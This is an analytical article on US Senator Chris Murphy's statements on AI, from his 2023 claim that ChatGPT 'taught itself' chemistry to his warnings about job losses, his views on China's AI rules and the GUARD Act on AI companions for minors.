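# Senator Chris Murphy's warnings about AI and calls for regulation

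## March 2023: the claim that ChatGPT taught itself chemistry

Chris Murphy is a Democratic politician who has represented Connecticut in the US Senate since January 2013. Many people first heard his views on artificial intelligence in March 2023, when he wrote a short post about ChatGPT that AI researchers ridiculed. OpenAI had released the chatbot the previous November. In August 2025 Time magazine put Murphy on its list of notable people in AI, and *TIME100 AI 2025* (Perrigo, 2025) described an essay in which he accused the leading companies of racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.

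Murphy's committee seats give him some say over federal agencies' budgets, schools, workplaces and dealings with China (Office of Senator Chris Murphy, *Murphy Maintains Seat on Appropriations, Health, Education, Labor, and Foreign Relations Committees*). He is a left-wing populist on economic policy. *Democrats Must Propose Solutions as Big as the Problems Americans are Facing* (Murphy, 2026) describes a man who worked at Walmart for seventeen years for little more than the minimum wage and then had to live on Social Security and food stamps. Murphy appears in lists of Democrats who might run for president in 2028, including those of NBC News, The Guardian and The New York Times, and *Murphy hits US campaign trail, seeks to boost CT 'No Kings' rallies* (Hagen, 2026) reported plans to campaign in five battleground states before the midterm elections. On 1 November 2026 his chief of staff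 said that he was in hospital after a stroke and that his team expected a full recovery (Parks, *Sen. Chris Murphy hospitalized after suffering stroke, office says*, 2026).

US states write their own AI laws, but the Constitution lets Congress override them with a federal law on the same subject. This power, called preemption, matters for nearly everything Murphy has since proposed.

### The post, and how a language model comes by chemistry

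On 26 March 2023 (27 March in some time zones), Murphy wrote on Twitter that "ChatGPT taught itself to do advanced chemistry." He said that the skill "wasn't built into the model" and that nobody had programmed it. According to Murphy, ChatGPT had "decided to teach itself" and then shared what it knew with anyone who asked. He ended with "Something is coming. We aren't ready." Gizmodo (2023) published the full text and the first replies.

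ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system that developers train on billions of web pages, books and scientific papers to predict what comes next in a text. This material includes chemistry textbook chapters, forum answers about titration, and molecules in SMILES, a notation that spells a molecule as a line of characters (ethanol is CCO). Chemistry makes up a small share of the total. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2026) puts the training text of Meta's Llama 3 model at 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The largest open collection of chemistry text has about 75 billion tokens, half of one percent of that number.

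The model is then trained to predict the next token. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might follow, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually followed more probable. Formally, training lowers the sum of −log p(next token | all preceding tokens) over the whole collection. Nothing in that formula is specific to chemistry, but a model that must continue "hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide react to give water and" will predict better if its parameters capture something about acids and bases. Over trillions of tokens, the parameters come to encode a good deal of chemistry.

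After this stage, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. So OpenAI paid people to write sample answers and rank the model's attempts, then used the rankings to adjust the parameters towards answers people preferred. This tuning changed how ChatGPT responds more than the information it can draw on. It still produces one likely word at a time, as OpenAI explained to the Senate later in 2023 in testimony collected in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI*.

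Held against that process, the post fares unevenly:

- "Nobody programmed it to learn complicated chemistry" is largely right. No engineer wrote rules about valence, and chemistry was not the aim of the training. OpenAI did choose the text.
- "It wasn't built into the model" is true if it means that nobody coded the chemistry by hand. It is false if it means that the chemistry came from nowhere.
- "Taught itself" is loose, since an algorithm that OpenAI wrote and ran did the adjusting. Researchers themselves call this kind of training "self-supervised", though, because the text supplies its own answers. Murphy was nearer to the field's usage here than the replies suggested.
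- "Decided" is wrong. At no point in the process does the model choose what to study.
- The claim that ChatGPT itself made the knowledge available is wrong in the same way. As the linguist Emily Bender told Gizmodo, the chatbot answers the public's questions because OpenAI gave it an interface for doing so.

The word "advanced" in Murphy's claim was also doubtful, though hardly anyone argued about it. Castro Nascimento and Pimentel ran some of the first tests of ChatGPT on chemistry, and *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* gives their scores. ChatGPT got about 27% of conversions between compound names and SMILES right, and mixed up benzene with cyclohexene, which first-year students learn to distinguish. It scored 58% on the structures of coordination compounds and 100% on whether polymers dissolve in water. Clark and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, the model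 behind the free version, solved 10% of their salt problems and none of their titration problems.

The claim had more basis in GPT-4, which OpenAI had released twelve days before the post. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, had been testing early versions for OpenAI since September 2022 as part of a "red team", a group hired to look for harmful or unintended behaviour. The model both impressed and worried him. In April 2023, according to Business Insider's *A professor hired by OpenAI to test GPT-4 says there's 'significant risk'* (2023), White warned that people could use it for dangerous chemistry. A month later, in an article summarised by the University of Rochester's *Large language models could be the catalyst for a new era* (2023), he predicted that language models were "about to be stapled to every tool in chemistry," though he listed their habit of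 making things up among the problems still to solve. By December, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, had built Coscientist, a GPT-4 system for planning experiments, and were testing whether it could use the yields of past reactions to pick conditions for the next ones. Murphy had therefore heard correctly in March 2023 that something was happening in chemistry, but he attributed it to ChatGPT, whose standard version was still failing at titration.

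### What the researchers objected to, and what Murphy answered

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that the description was "dangerously misinformed" and added, "Every sentence is incorrect." Timnit Gebru, formerly co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, asked Murphy not to spread misinformation. The software engineer Grady Booch told him to inform himself better and also complained to the press that OpenAI would not disclose what text it had trained on, as quoted in The Daily Beast's *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren't Ready for the AI Boom*. His complaint has some bearing on Murphy's post, because outsiders could not check how much chemistry OpenAI had put in. Nature's *GPT-4 is here* (2023) reported that month that scientists were frustrated by the secrecy around GPT-4's engineering.

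Critics objected mainly to the suggestion that ChatGPT had agency. "It has no intentions," Mitchell told The Daily Beast. Bender feared that people who credit a chatbot with a mind will also trust its output, and that plausible text generated without regard to whether it is true will swamp reliable sources. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Gizmodo that such hype distracts from how few firms control the technology. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Biden White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights, spoke to VentureBeat of "fear-mongering" that crowds out problems such as the automated systems behind the auditing of Black taxpayers at three times the rate of white taxpayers. He did not doubt that Murphy was "genuinely concerned". Meredith Broussard of New York University was the mildest critic. She saw Murphy as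 a lawmaker learning in public and found nothing wrong with that.

Murphy replied irritably within hours. He wrote that it was "easy and fun to terminology shame policymakers on tech," and that of course he knew AI does not learn like a human. "I'm using shorthand," he explained. He argued that handing so many human functions to AI could be disastrous and that the country was not discussing it properly. He said he was not talking about AI going rogue. He also accused the critics of trying to bully policymakers out of regulating.

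Murphy's defence that he was using shorthand works for "taught itself" but not for "decided", because nothing happened that the word could describe. The premise he defended, about handing over human functions, is not in his original post and reads like an early draft of his 2025 speeches. His charge of bullying was unfair to the people he aimed it at. Bender was calling for regulation of data collection and automated decisions that week. Mitchell (2023), in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, regretted not wording her reply more politely but found the accusation "strange and ironic", since many of the critics wanted the same transparency and accountability from technology companies that Murphy did.

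Some of the corrections were no better than the post. Twitter users attached a note to the post that called ChatGPT "a system of averages" and denied that it did any "actual learning", as quoted in Vice's *For the Love of God, AI Chatbots Can't 'Decide' to Do Anything*. Machine learning means adjusting a model's parameters so that it predicts better, and ChatGPT was trained this way. The Daily Beast compared ChatGPT to the predictive text on a phone and called its model "GPT-3.4", which never existed.

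### Where the claim probably came from

An unnamed source "with close knowledge of the situation" told The Daily Beast that Murphy's post stemmed from "The A.I. Dilemma", a talk Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave shortly before GPT-4 came out. The two co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit best known for its part in the documentary *The Social Dilemma*. The wording of the talk supports the source's account. In The Singju Post's transcript, Harris says that language models "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry," that this was discovered about a week earlier, and that ChatGPT now beat many systems built specially for research chemistry. Raskin adds that people found this out only after the product had shipped. Harris names no study, but he says the finding put the recipe for nerve gas within reach of 100 million people, a far stronger claim than Murphy's.

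Murphy could also have come across the claim in Washington. *The AI Dilemma* says the Center for Humane Technology had shown the slides to heads of institutions there. Venkatasubramanian complained to VentureBeat about a "show-and-tell in D.C. and San Francisco", which fits the talk, although he named nobody. One anonymous source and a close match of phrasing are not proof, but no other explanation has much support.

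If this was the source, Murphy's claim left out a caveat. Harris and Raskin called the new models "gollems", after the clay figure of Jewish folklore that comes to life, but Harris immediately said they did not mean that the models had minds or goals of their own. They then spoke for an hour about models teaching themselves things, and a listener could easily conclude that the models had "decided" to do so.

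### Emergent abilities

The talk drew on a real scientific puzzle, emergent abilities, which are skills that appear in larger models though nobody trained for them specifically. Raskin's examples were models that fail at arithmetic as they grow until, "boom", they can do it, and a model that began to answer questions in Persian after being trained to answer only in English. The idea was widespread that spring. Scientific American's *What You Need to Know about GPT-4* stated as fact that GPT-4 had such abilities.

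Its main academic statement was *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), in which Wei, Tay and colleagues gathered dozens of tasks on which small models score near chance and large ones suddenly do much better. They argued that nobody could have predicted the jumps by extrapolating from the small models. A month after Murphy's post, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come largely from how researchers score the answers. If an answer is five tokens long and counts only when all five are right, a model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a jump on a graph. When they rescored arithmetic by how close each answer came,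 most of the jump became a gradual improvement. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large set of tests occurred under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

Schaeffer and colleagues did not deny that large models can do things that small ones cannot. They disputed whether those abilities appear unpredictably, and both sides had a point. If performance improves smoothly when measured in the right units, a company could, in principle, predict a skill before it appears. But a chemist who follows a synthesis route needs every step to be correct, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters in the laboratory, and that score can still rise sharply between one model and the next. Both papers are consistent with the post's claim that "nobody programmed it", but neither describes a model deciding anything.

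### The post after reinforcement learning

Since 2023, developers have added another kind of training, reinforcement learning, which changes how Murphy's post reads. A model attempts problems, a checker scores the attempts, and the scores are used to adjust the model's parameters. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes a model called ether0, which was trained this way on 640,730 chemistry problems. Andrew White, the former GPT-4 tester, was one of the project's two leaders at the research organisation FutureHouse.

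They started from a general model made by the French company Mistral and showed it 14,021 examples of written-out reasoning from another model, DeepSeek-R1. They kept examples that ended in wrong answers, because on many of the tasks DeepSeek-R1 was right less than 1% of the time; the point was to show what reasoning about molecules looks like. Trial and error did most of the rest. For each problem the model wrote a group of answers, and each answer i earned a reward r, normally 1 if it was correct and in the right format and 0 if not. The training algorithm then computed an advantage for each answer,

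A = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

and made answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less so. If every answer in a group was right, or every one wrong, the model learned next to nothing from that problem.

ether0 predicted the products of reactions with 70% accuracy after 46,000 training examples, while an established specialist program reached 64.1% after about 480,000. On questions that called for a molecule or a reaction as the answer, ether0 beat the general models of early 2025 and four human contractors, who had a drawing program but no internet. On multiple-choice questions it scored about the same as OpenAI's o1, at 50.1% against 52.2%. A version trained without the written reasoning did worse on most tasks, which counts somewhat against Bender's 2023 remark that these systems do not understand language, "much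 less reason". In one puzzle the model apparently could not name the molecule it was working out, azaleatin, and made up the label "quercetin-C".

"Taught itself" is a fair description of much of this. The model produced the attempts and got better at finding answers that nobody had shown it. But the original post's soundest line, "Nobody programmed it to learn complicated chemistry", is not true of ether0, because Narayanan and colleagues set out to teach it only chemistry. They picked the 375 tasks, built the checkers and ran the final round on 384 processors for four days. The training also left the model unable to hold an ordinary conversation, and they did not expect it to do well on inorganic chemistry, which they had hardly covered.

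## 2025: the warning about jobs and the race with China

Murphy returned to AI in 2025 with an economic argument. In March he travelled to Silicon Valley and met leading AI companies, venture capitalists, whistleblowers and academics, an aide told Axios. The companies and investors told him that anything was worth it to win against China. Murphy doubted this. He had watched Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and others call for regulation on Capitol Hill, then back away from it after Donald Trump returned to office.

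On Monday 16 June, Murphy published an essay on Substack accusing the industry of a "fraud" on the public and on "our pliant, gullible political leaders". By this he meant the claim that rules at home would hand the lead to China. He made the same case that month at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, probably on or about 20 June. The trip's other stop was Bucharest, where Agerpres' *U.S. Senator Chris Murphy in Bucharest in bid to strengthen bilateral relationship* (2025) places him on Saturday 21 June.

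Murphy's Paris speech was a reply to Vice President JD Vance, who had spoken at an AI summit in the city on 11 February. Shivaram (2025) reported for NPR that Vance had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Adamson and Madhani (2025) of the Associated Press reported his warning that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry. Vance refused to view AI as a "purely disruptive technology" that would inevitably automate away the workforce, and promised policies to make workers more productive. Murphy answered that automating away the workforce "is exactly what unregulated, unchecked AI will do". His office published extracts in *Murphy Delivers Speech on Dangers of Unregulated AI During CODEL to Europe* (a CODEL is a congressional delegation).

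Murphy also told Perrigo, for the Time profile in August, that the issue would be "good politics" for whichever party took the threat to jobs more seriously. On 29 September he spoke at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, at an event about purpose in the age of AI. He warned of "political disintegration" if the job market changed too much, according to Acronym's newsletter *EOD*.

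### The argument

The extracts from the June essay that Sen. Chris Murphy's office released, with a sentence quoted in Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*, give an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. AI companies care only about profit, and they are racing each other to bring "job-killing AGI" to consumers. Talk of ethical AI is "whitewash".
2. Once AI reasons better than people, it will "undoubtedly be a net job killer, not a job creator".
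3. The new jobs that do appear will mostly go to countries with lower wages, as manufacturing jobs did.
4. Every executive Murphy met admitted to having built a machine that the company could not understand or control.
5. So the market will not protect workers, and government has to.

In Paris, Murphy predicted that AI would bring faster medical advances, cheaper production and more efficient administration, and he ranked it above the printing press and the internet. But at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, he said that to him victory "looks like preventing the worst, more so than capturing the best", according to *Murphy In Munich On AI*, from his office.

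The first premise is stronger than the argument needs. Even a company whose managers worry about unemployment will release its product if it expects a rival to release one next month, so the argument doesn't have to assume bad motives. Murphy's list of companies in the race is also odd, because alongside Google, OpenAI and Anthropic it includes Apple, which had announced no plan to build AGI.

The third premise is hard to reconcile with the second. Companies move work abroad when it still requires people and workers there will do it for lower pay. If AGI does the work, low wages in another country matter much less, and the call centre and back-office jobs that have already moved there are among the easiest to automate. Companies could still offshore some of the remaining human work, such as labelling training data, but this would be a small part of the job loss Murphy predicts.

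Murphy's account of what executives admitted rests on private meetings, though some of them have said part of it in public. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) of something "fiendishly complex" inside AI systems "which we can neither fully explain or predict". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei) that it was "deeply unclear" whether society was mature enough for the power it was about to receive. Neither man said that his company had lost control of its models. A company may be unable to explain why a model gave an answer and still be able to withdraw the model from sale. The admission also does little to support the argument about jobs. A machine that nobody can control is a reason for safety rules, but employers are unlikely to replace workers with it because they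 need machines they can rely on.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, which Murphy supported in the essay by calling massive displacement "just common sense".

### Half of which jobs?

At Brookings, Murphy warned that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs, according to Quiver Quantitative's *Murphy Addresses AI's Potential Impact on Jobs and Social Connection* (2025), a machine-written summary of his press release. Amodei had given Axios a matching estimate that May, saying that AI could eliminate half of these jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, as RealClearBooks' *Work Will Always Matter* (2026) recounts. Both estimates of job losses cover only entry-level office jobs, which are a fraction of all employment. Jim Farley, the head of Ford, made a much larger claim that summer when he said that AI would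 replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States, as quoted in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*.

The unemployment part of Amodei's forecast, which runs until May 2030, is the easier part to check. About 170 million Americans were working or looking for work in mid-2025, and a little over 4% of them were unemployed. A rate of 10% would mean about 10 million more people out of work than in mid-2025, and a rate of 20% would mean about 27 million more.

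Murphy took his figure from Amodei, one of the people he accused of whitewash. Amodei may have been warning the public even though it went against his commercial interest, but claiming to be able to replace half of all junior office workers may also help a company raise money. Either way, the figure was a guess by someone who sees the technology early, and it was not based on a study of employers.

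Other executives spoke about their own workforces. Andy Jassy told Amazon's staff in June 2025 that AI tools would reduce the corporate workforce. Marc Benioff of Salesforce said AI did 30% to 50% of the work at his company, according to The Fulcrum, which also reported layoffs at Microsoft driven partly by AI. These statements are better evidence than a forecast about the whole economy, since the speakers decide whom to hire. But a chief executive who wants to cut costs anyway may prefer to give AI as the reason for job cuts.

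### What the employment data show

Two days after Murphy's Brookings speech, Molly Kinder, who had been on the programme with him, published a study of the American labour market with the Budget Lab at Yale. The researchers asked how far the mix of occupations had shifted since the release of ChatGPT. They used a dissimilarity index,

D = ½ Σ |sᵢ(now) − sᵢ(start)|,

where sᵢ is the share of workers in occupation i. The index gives the fraction of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the old mix. After nearly three years it stood only about one percentage point higher than at the same stage of the internet's spread, and part of the shift had begun before ChatGPT existed. The pace was consistent with the early years of the computer and the internet, Kinder said on a podcast from Brookings (2025), though she and her colleagues had put the words "for now" in the title.

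A Stanford study from August 2025, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, had very different findings. It used monthly payroll records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare people of the same age in occupations more and less exposed to AI, adjusting for shocks that hit a whole firm at once. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed. Among software developers of that age, it was down nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

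Both results can be true. Workers in their early twenties in exposed occupations are a small part of the labour force, and the Yale index takes no account of age. If a software firm stops hiring graduates and keeps its senior programmers, the share of Americans who are programmers hardly changes. The Stanford result is also what one would expect to see first if Amodei's prediction were coming true. But it could also be explained by technology companies hiring too many people during the pandemic and interest rates then rising sharply, since junior workers are usually the first affected. Controls for each firm's overall performance remove some of that effect, but perhaps not all of it.

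Danish data are more reassuring than the Yale study. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked a survey of 25,000 workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their time. Neither earnings nor hours changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. Their data stop in 2024, and Danish employers may behave differently from American ones.

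None of these studies covers the AI agents of 2026, but reporting from that year suggests that large job losses had still not come. In July, experts expected AI to change tasks at work more than cause mass unemployment, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). In October, Blake (2026) wrote in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that widespread AI-driven unemployment "has not yet materialized". The national unemployment rate would be slow to show such losses in any case. In a hearing exchange posted by Capitol Releases, witnesses were asked which figures Congress should watch. One named layoffs, and another named the unemployment rate within AI-affected industries.

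### What the machines can do, and what that leaves out

AI capability has changed much faster than employment. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that human professionals have already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's. At launch, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the figure it listed for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

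The 2.5% figure is no longer reassuring, but completing 41.3% of projects is far from doing 41.3% of jobs. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan complains that people misread rising benchmark scores as a sign that agents are about to take all our jobs, and he studies what else matters when a business puts an agent to work. Some of these factors are obvious. A client does not know in advance which projects will come back usable, so someone has to check them all and answer for any mistakes. Freelance projects also come with a written brief and a finished product to deliver, whereas much of an office job is working out what the brief should be.

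Even where AI does save labour, the number of jobs depends on demand. Suppose that AI cuts the labour needed for each unit of a service by a fraction a, that labour is the only cost, and that the whole saving goes into a lower price. If demand has a constant price elasticity ε (roughly, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%), employment changes by a factor of

(1 − a)^(1 − ε).

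With a 40% saving, employment falls by about 23% if the elasticity is 0.5, but rises by about 29% if it is 1.5, because customers buy so much more. Accountancy may resemble the first case and software the second, but no benchmark measures the elasticity.

Economists usually add that new technology also creates new tasks. A May 2025 speech published by the Federal Reserve (2025) predicted that AI would replace people in some tasks, complement them in others and spur new tasks that humans will perform, "at least initially". Murphy's argument depends on that qualification. The economists' reasoning assumes that people will do whatever work remains. If machines can do the extra work and the new tasks as well, more demand means more machines, and the history of the railway or the computer is a poor guide. Murphy's "net job killer" sentence applies to AI that reasons better than a human. The employment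 data so far concern AI that did not reason better than a human, or did not do so across most of a job. They are therefore evidence against the claim that the collapse has begun, but much weaker evidence about what would happen under Murphy's condition. There is also no evidence to support his "undoubtedly".

The case for action may not depend on the prediction of job losses. Tawil (2026) argues in *The AI Labor Debate* that AI could hollow out jobs, reshape them gradually, create new ones or do all three, and that the reasons to start preparing hold whichever happens. In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats introduced a bill that would prepare for job losses without assuming they will happen. It would set federal minimum standards for unemployment benefits, which now normally last up to 26 weeks, and would let them run for 52 weeks only if unemployment reached 8.5%.

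### Does China regulate and still compete?

Murphy responded that the argument about China "assumes, wrongly, that the Chinese will put no constraints" on their own AI. He wrote that China had built some of the world's earliest AI rules between 2021 and 2023, was working towards a national AI law, and had still produced DeepSeek, whose model startled American investors in January 2025.

He was right about the rules. China issued regulations on recommendation algorithms at the end of 2021, on "deep synthesis" (synthetic media, including deepfakes) in 2022 and on generative AI in July 2023. They bind companies in ways that no American federal law does. A firm offering a chatbot that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm, and its output must uphold "core socialist values".

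That phrase shows how far the rules differ from what Murphy wants. They are mainly meant to control what the public gets to read. The 2023 measures do not apply to systems that a company builds but does not offer to the Chinese public, so they hardly limit the race to develop AGI in the laboratory. Beijing also softened the measures between the draft and the final text, apparently because regulators worried about losing the race too. The draft made providers responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data, while the final version requires them to take effective steps to improve it.

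Murphy's description of a national AI law in China was out of date when he published it. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from the 2025 plan, which appeared a month before the essay. China kept adding narrower rules, including compulsory labels for AI-generated content from September 2025. The Chinese outlet ifeng reported that on 3 November 2026 the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The announcement makes Murphy's description more accurate than it was in 2025, though it also confirms that the law had not yet been passed.

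His weakest claim about China concerns workers. In Paris he said that Beijing was more thoughtful about controlling job loss and was not using its citizens as "guinea pigs". The one notable protection for workers in China's early rules requires platforms that assign work by algorithm, such as food delivery apps, to respect workers' pay and rest. It does not protect workers who are replaced by software. *notes on AI, labor, and China*, from jasmi.news, describes visits to Chinese companies, including robotics firms that were glad to explain that automating human workers was their selling point. One ran a pharmacy where a robot worked around the clock. Fear of losing jobs to AI seemed milder in China than in the United States.

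China shows that a country can regulate AI and stay close behind the leader, though it is unclear how much further it would have got without the rules. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the American ban on advanced chips.

### The case for speed, and Murphy's reply

Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post the day after Trump's inauguration to tell the president that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen had called a Chinese victory the single greatest risk of AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites both and concludes that the race narrative serves the people who promote it, which may be true but doesn't make the narrative wrong.

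The strongest version of the argument is that whoever has the best AI gains military and commercial power and sets the standards that others adopt, and that American rules slow American companies but not Chinese ones. A small delay could do far more harm than it seems to, the argument goes, because AI now helps to build the next AI and even a lead of a few months could widen. American companies also need enormous numbers of data centres. Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation, warned in the summer of 2025 that a populist movement was threatening the computing capacity meant to counter China. On this view, Chinese censorship rules are weak counterevidence because Beijing can waive them whenever they get in the way.

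Murphy wrote that America should want the jobs and the power, and American rather than Chinese standards. In the June essay, he added that he wanted to win the race too, but "not at any cost". He argues that a country that wrecks its labour market and culture on the way to AGI has not won anything, and that China would "cheer" it on. The strength of this argument depends on whether unregulated AI would lead to mass unemployment. He also says little here about how much a given rule would slow AI development.

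A lead over China may be worth less than the industry supposes. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), an essay by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, argues against giving up regulation to win the race. Abiri disputes that a lead lasts, that regulation greatly slows innovation, and that deregulating to gain a lead makes a country safer. On the first point, he notes that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A hawk could read the same numbers as a reason to hurry. But if rivals catch up within months regardless, a country gains less by dropping rules that would have lasted for years.

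In Munich, Murphy suggested starting with watermarks on AI-generated content and keeping children away from chatbots. These steps would favour no company over another and seem unlikely to make the United States lose its lead, but they would not save an accountant's job. The industry's objection would apply to a rule strong enough to slow the replacement of workers. Murphy did not specify such a rule in his general call for "government policy and intervention".

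In June 2025, Axios called Murphy's position on China "less popular in Washington these days", but a year later it was ordinary. IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026) reported that lawmakers of both parties warned that the United States could lose its edge unless it strengthened safeguards. In PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety without losing race* (2026), the Virginia senator argued that the country could make AI safer and still compete. *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the Colorado senator wanted to race China while regulating the most advanced models the way nuclear weapons and aeroplanes are regulated.

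If both countries slowed down, neither would have to choose between safety and the lead. In September 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues wrote to Trump asking him to negotiate common guardrails for frontier models with Xi Jinping, as the Senate Commerce Committee announced in *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Murphy had told the Munich audience that he thought a president would be slow to try because AI and technology companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on American politics to kill any enthusiasm for regulation.

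## 2025 and 2026: friendship, children and schools

Murphy also worries about people whose jobs are safe. Since the Paris and Brookings speeches he has warned that Americans are handing conversation, friendship, creative work and moral judgement to machines, and that they will lose skills they no longer practise and some of their sense of purpose. A shy fifteen-year-old may find a chatbot easier to talk to than a classmate, because it is available at two in the morning and seldom disagrees. But people learn to argue, apologise and put up with each other through practice, and a teenager who avoids it may find talking to classmates even harder.

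A teenager loses some practice at friendship when time with a chatbot replaces time with a friend, but may lose nothing when it replaces scrolling alone.

Murphy was working on loneliness before he turned to AI. In April 2023 he and three other senators introduced the Protecting Kids on Social Media Act, which would have barred children under 13 from social media, required a parent's consent for older minors and stopped platforms from using minors' data to recommend content. That July he proposed the National Strategy for Social Connection Act, which would have created a White House office for social connection, but Congress passed neither bill.

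### The GUARD Act

On 28 October 2025 Murphy joined Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, in introducing the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for anyone under 18. An AI companion is a chatbot built or used to act as a friend, partner or confidant. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026 while parents who blame chatbots for their children's deaths or self-harm watched, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2026).

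The committee rewrote the bill. Its version, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), has four main parts:

- A chatbot counts as a companion if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user and also does one of two things. Either it keeps expressing affection or engages with the user's emotional disclosures, or it keeps up a persona and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or "social entity".
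- Companies must freeze every existing companion account on the day the law takes effect and reopen it only when the user proves to be an adult. New users must prove it when they sign up. An identity document will do, as will age information from a bank, an app store or a phone's operating system. Typing in a birth date will not.
- Every chatbot, companion or not, must tell users of all ages at the start of each conversation that it is not human and does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. It may not pose as a licensed professional.
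- A company commits a crime if it offers the public a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that the chatbot engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to suicide, self-injury or violence. The maximum fine is $250,000 per offence, and there is no prison term.

The October version went much further in some respects. It required accounts and age checks for almost every general chatbot and criminalized offering one that merely posed "a risk" of soliciting minors sexually. But it capped fines at $100,000. Both versions let states keep any law that protects users at least as well.

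In early December 2026 the bill was apparently still awaiting a full Senate vote. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. House members introduced a companion bill on the day of the committee vote, according to K-12 Dive, but in June the House passed a different package of child-safety measures. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators called that package "toothless" and that a Senate committee had advanced four proposals of its own on addictive design and chatbots.

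### Privacy, speech and isolated teenagers

To keep children out, a company has to check adults too. An adult who wants to talk to an AI companion about grief or sexuality would first have to link the account to a legal identity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, points out that millions of Americans lack current identity documents or accounts at major banks, and that others will stay away because they don't trust the checks. The bill requires companies to collect as little data as possible, encrypt it, delete it when they no longer need it and never sell it. These rules limit what a thief could steal, but users would still lose their anonymity.

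The EFF also finds the definition of a companion vague. A customer service chatbot that recognises frustration and responds kindly might fall under it, and a small developer facing $250,000 per violation may block everyone under 18. The bill's constitutionality is uncertain. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, but in 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. Most companion chat is not pornographic, so the video game ruling looks like the closer precedent, unless courts decide that a chatbot's output is not speech. The committee added a clause that would keep the rest of the law in force if a court struck out part of it.

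The bill may deprive some teenagers of a useful tool. The EFF gives the example of a family that thinks a chatbot helps an isolated teenager practise social interaction. Under the bill, the parents could not consent on the teenager's behalf. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that technology companies help to fund, prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Ambrose thinks bans and age checks repeat methods that did not work for social media.

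The sponsors have replied mostly by attacking the industry. Hawley told Fox News, in *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, that the bill had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". When the senators introduced it, Blumenthal said that companies had forfeited any claim to be trusted to act on their own, and Murphy accused them of wanting to addict children for profit. This is a fair reply to people who would leave the matter to the companies, but it doesn't address the EFF's objections about privacy and speech. Rewriting the bill was a better response to the EFF, which acknowledged that the changes dealt with some of its broadest concerns.

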